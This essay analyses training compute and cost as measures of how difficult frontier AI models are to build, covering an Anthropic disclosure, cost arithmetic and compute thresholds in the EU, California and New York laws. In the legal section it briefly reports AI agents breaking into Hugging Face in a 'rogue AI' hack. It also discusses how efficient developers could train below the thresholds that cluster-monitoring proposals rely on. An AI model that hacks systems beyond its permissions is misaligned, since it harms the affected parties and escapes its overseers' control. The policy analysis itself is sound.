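Training cost can overstate difficulty, because a team that trains inefficiently pays more for a model of the same quality. Suppose one team has a recipe that needs 10^25 FLOP and gets 40% utilisation from its H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, it pays $14 million. A second team's recipe needs four times the compute to reach the same quality, about the disadvantage that Falcon 180B had against Llama 2 70B, and it gets only 20% utilisation. It pays $112 million, eight times as much for the same result.

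Whether a team owns or rents its chips also changes what it pays, and that has nothing to do with its engineering.

Training cost is more informative when compared with the least that anyone has paid for an equally good model at the time. Spending eight times that minimum suggests that a team lacks something that teams near the minimum have. This comparison measures the team, though, and not how hard the model was for the first developer to build.

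### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to trust training compute less as a measure of difficulty. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. These include models that advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

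At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and newer chips would make it cheaper. People expected much higher costs. Cottier and colleagues extended their trend to a $1 billion run by the start of 2027, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting in April 2024 that developers would spend close to that on a single run the same year. The $140 million is also only 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

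The largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, suspects that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP. His guess of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 would cost about $420 million at the same prices. He also guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, which would cost about $2 billion. So the forecast of a billion-dollar run may be nearly right for the largest model, but it is little help in estimating what the others cost.

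Capability doesn't track compute in the other figures either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) compares them with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so it is better at predicting text, but it scores 137 on the index and o3 scores 149. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and early 2025 have the same loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5, so the improvement came after pretraining.

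Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

Mistral raised €1.7 billion in 2025, enough to rent the chips for more than a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP. If final runs are that cheap, such companies can afford them, and they remain behind the frontier because they lack the methods that let Anthropic use so little compute, or the research compute and people to find those methods. A newcomer whose methods were a third as efficient would need three times the compute for the same model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he concedes that the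 company has no access to their figures.

### Thresholds in the law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

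Some thresholds are in dollars. The stricter duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act, in the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, applied to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, though later amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

Legislators meant these thresholds to stand for capability or resources, and they are poor measures of engineering skill. Llama 3 405B, which has a deliberately conservative design, is above the European compute threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, whose engineering is much more unusual, is at a third of it. A revenue threshold is an even worse measure of skill, since revenue depends on how many customers a company has.

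*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using training compute as a first filter to pick out models that regulators should then test. It recommends updating the threshold and adding other measures over time. Compute works as a first filter because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and auditors can check the amount afterwards.

Until recently, the main worry was that a fixed compute threshold would catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI also concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

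McCandlish argues for lowering the compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish points out that algorithms account for many recent gains, that AI may soon speed up the search for better ones, and that a 10^26 threshold misses some capable models. He blames the threshold for SB 53 not applying when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that the law did not cover the incident. The change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal more credible. At the prices used above, the lower threshold would cover training runs that cost as little as $14 million, but limiting the rule to large developers would exempt most small companies.

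Both worries can be justified at once. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed any fixed compute threshold, while the most efficient developers build frontier models below it. A wasteful team therefore crosses the threshold sooner than a skilled one. Proposals to control AI internationally by monitoring large clusters face this problem, which is why backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for them. How bad it is depends on how skilled the developers of a secret project are. If they needed ten times as much compute as Anthropic to train the same model, inspectors would still have a good chance of noticing.

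SB 27, a Californian bill introduced on December 8, 2026, uses a measure that comes closer to capturing engineering skill than training cost does. It would apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the $1 billion includes staff pay as well as compute. The threshold therefore covers the experiments that the cost of a final training run leaves out, but it still measures engineers' pay rather than their ability.

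### Other ways to measure difficulty

One could measure a team's experience directly, for instance by adding up the years its members have spent training large models, as Ben Cottier did in 2022. Researchers can trace careers through the names on technical papers, as Zegart and Johnston did for DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic now publish little that would help. Experience also doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta had hundreds of people who had worked on Llama 3 when it produced the disappointing Llama 4.

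Counting the organisations that have trained a model above a certain size is easier, and it indicates how common the skill is, which the cost of a single model cannot. If 30 organisations have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the skill to do so can't be very rare. A low count is harder to interpret, because it may mean that few organisations have the chips, or that few want to spend the money. Ideally, one would count how many of the organisations with enough chips had tried and how many had succeeded. But it is hard to establish even whether a company has tried, as with Apple, Microsoft and Amazon.

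The weak claim about skill concerns delay, and the closest measure of delay is the time others take to match a known model. About a year passed between GPT-3 and the first models of similar size from other companies. Reka came close to GPT-4 after 13 months, and DeepSeek followed o1 with R1 after four months. These gaps suggest that a lack of skill now delays followers less than it did, although more money, better public software and training on rivals' outputs have all helped shorten the gaps.

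Delay is a better measure of difficulty when combined with the compute the follower used. Epoch AI guesses that R1 needed only a tenth as much compute as o1, so DeepSeek was late but didn't waste compute. If a follower took two years and used ten times as much compute as the leader, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacked skill, particularly if it had owned the chips from the start.
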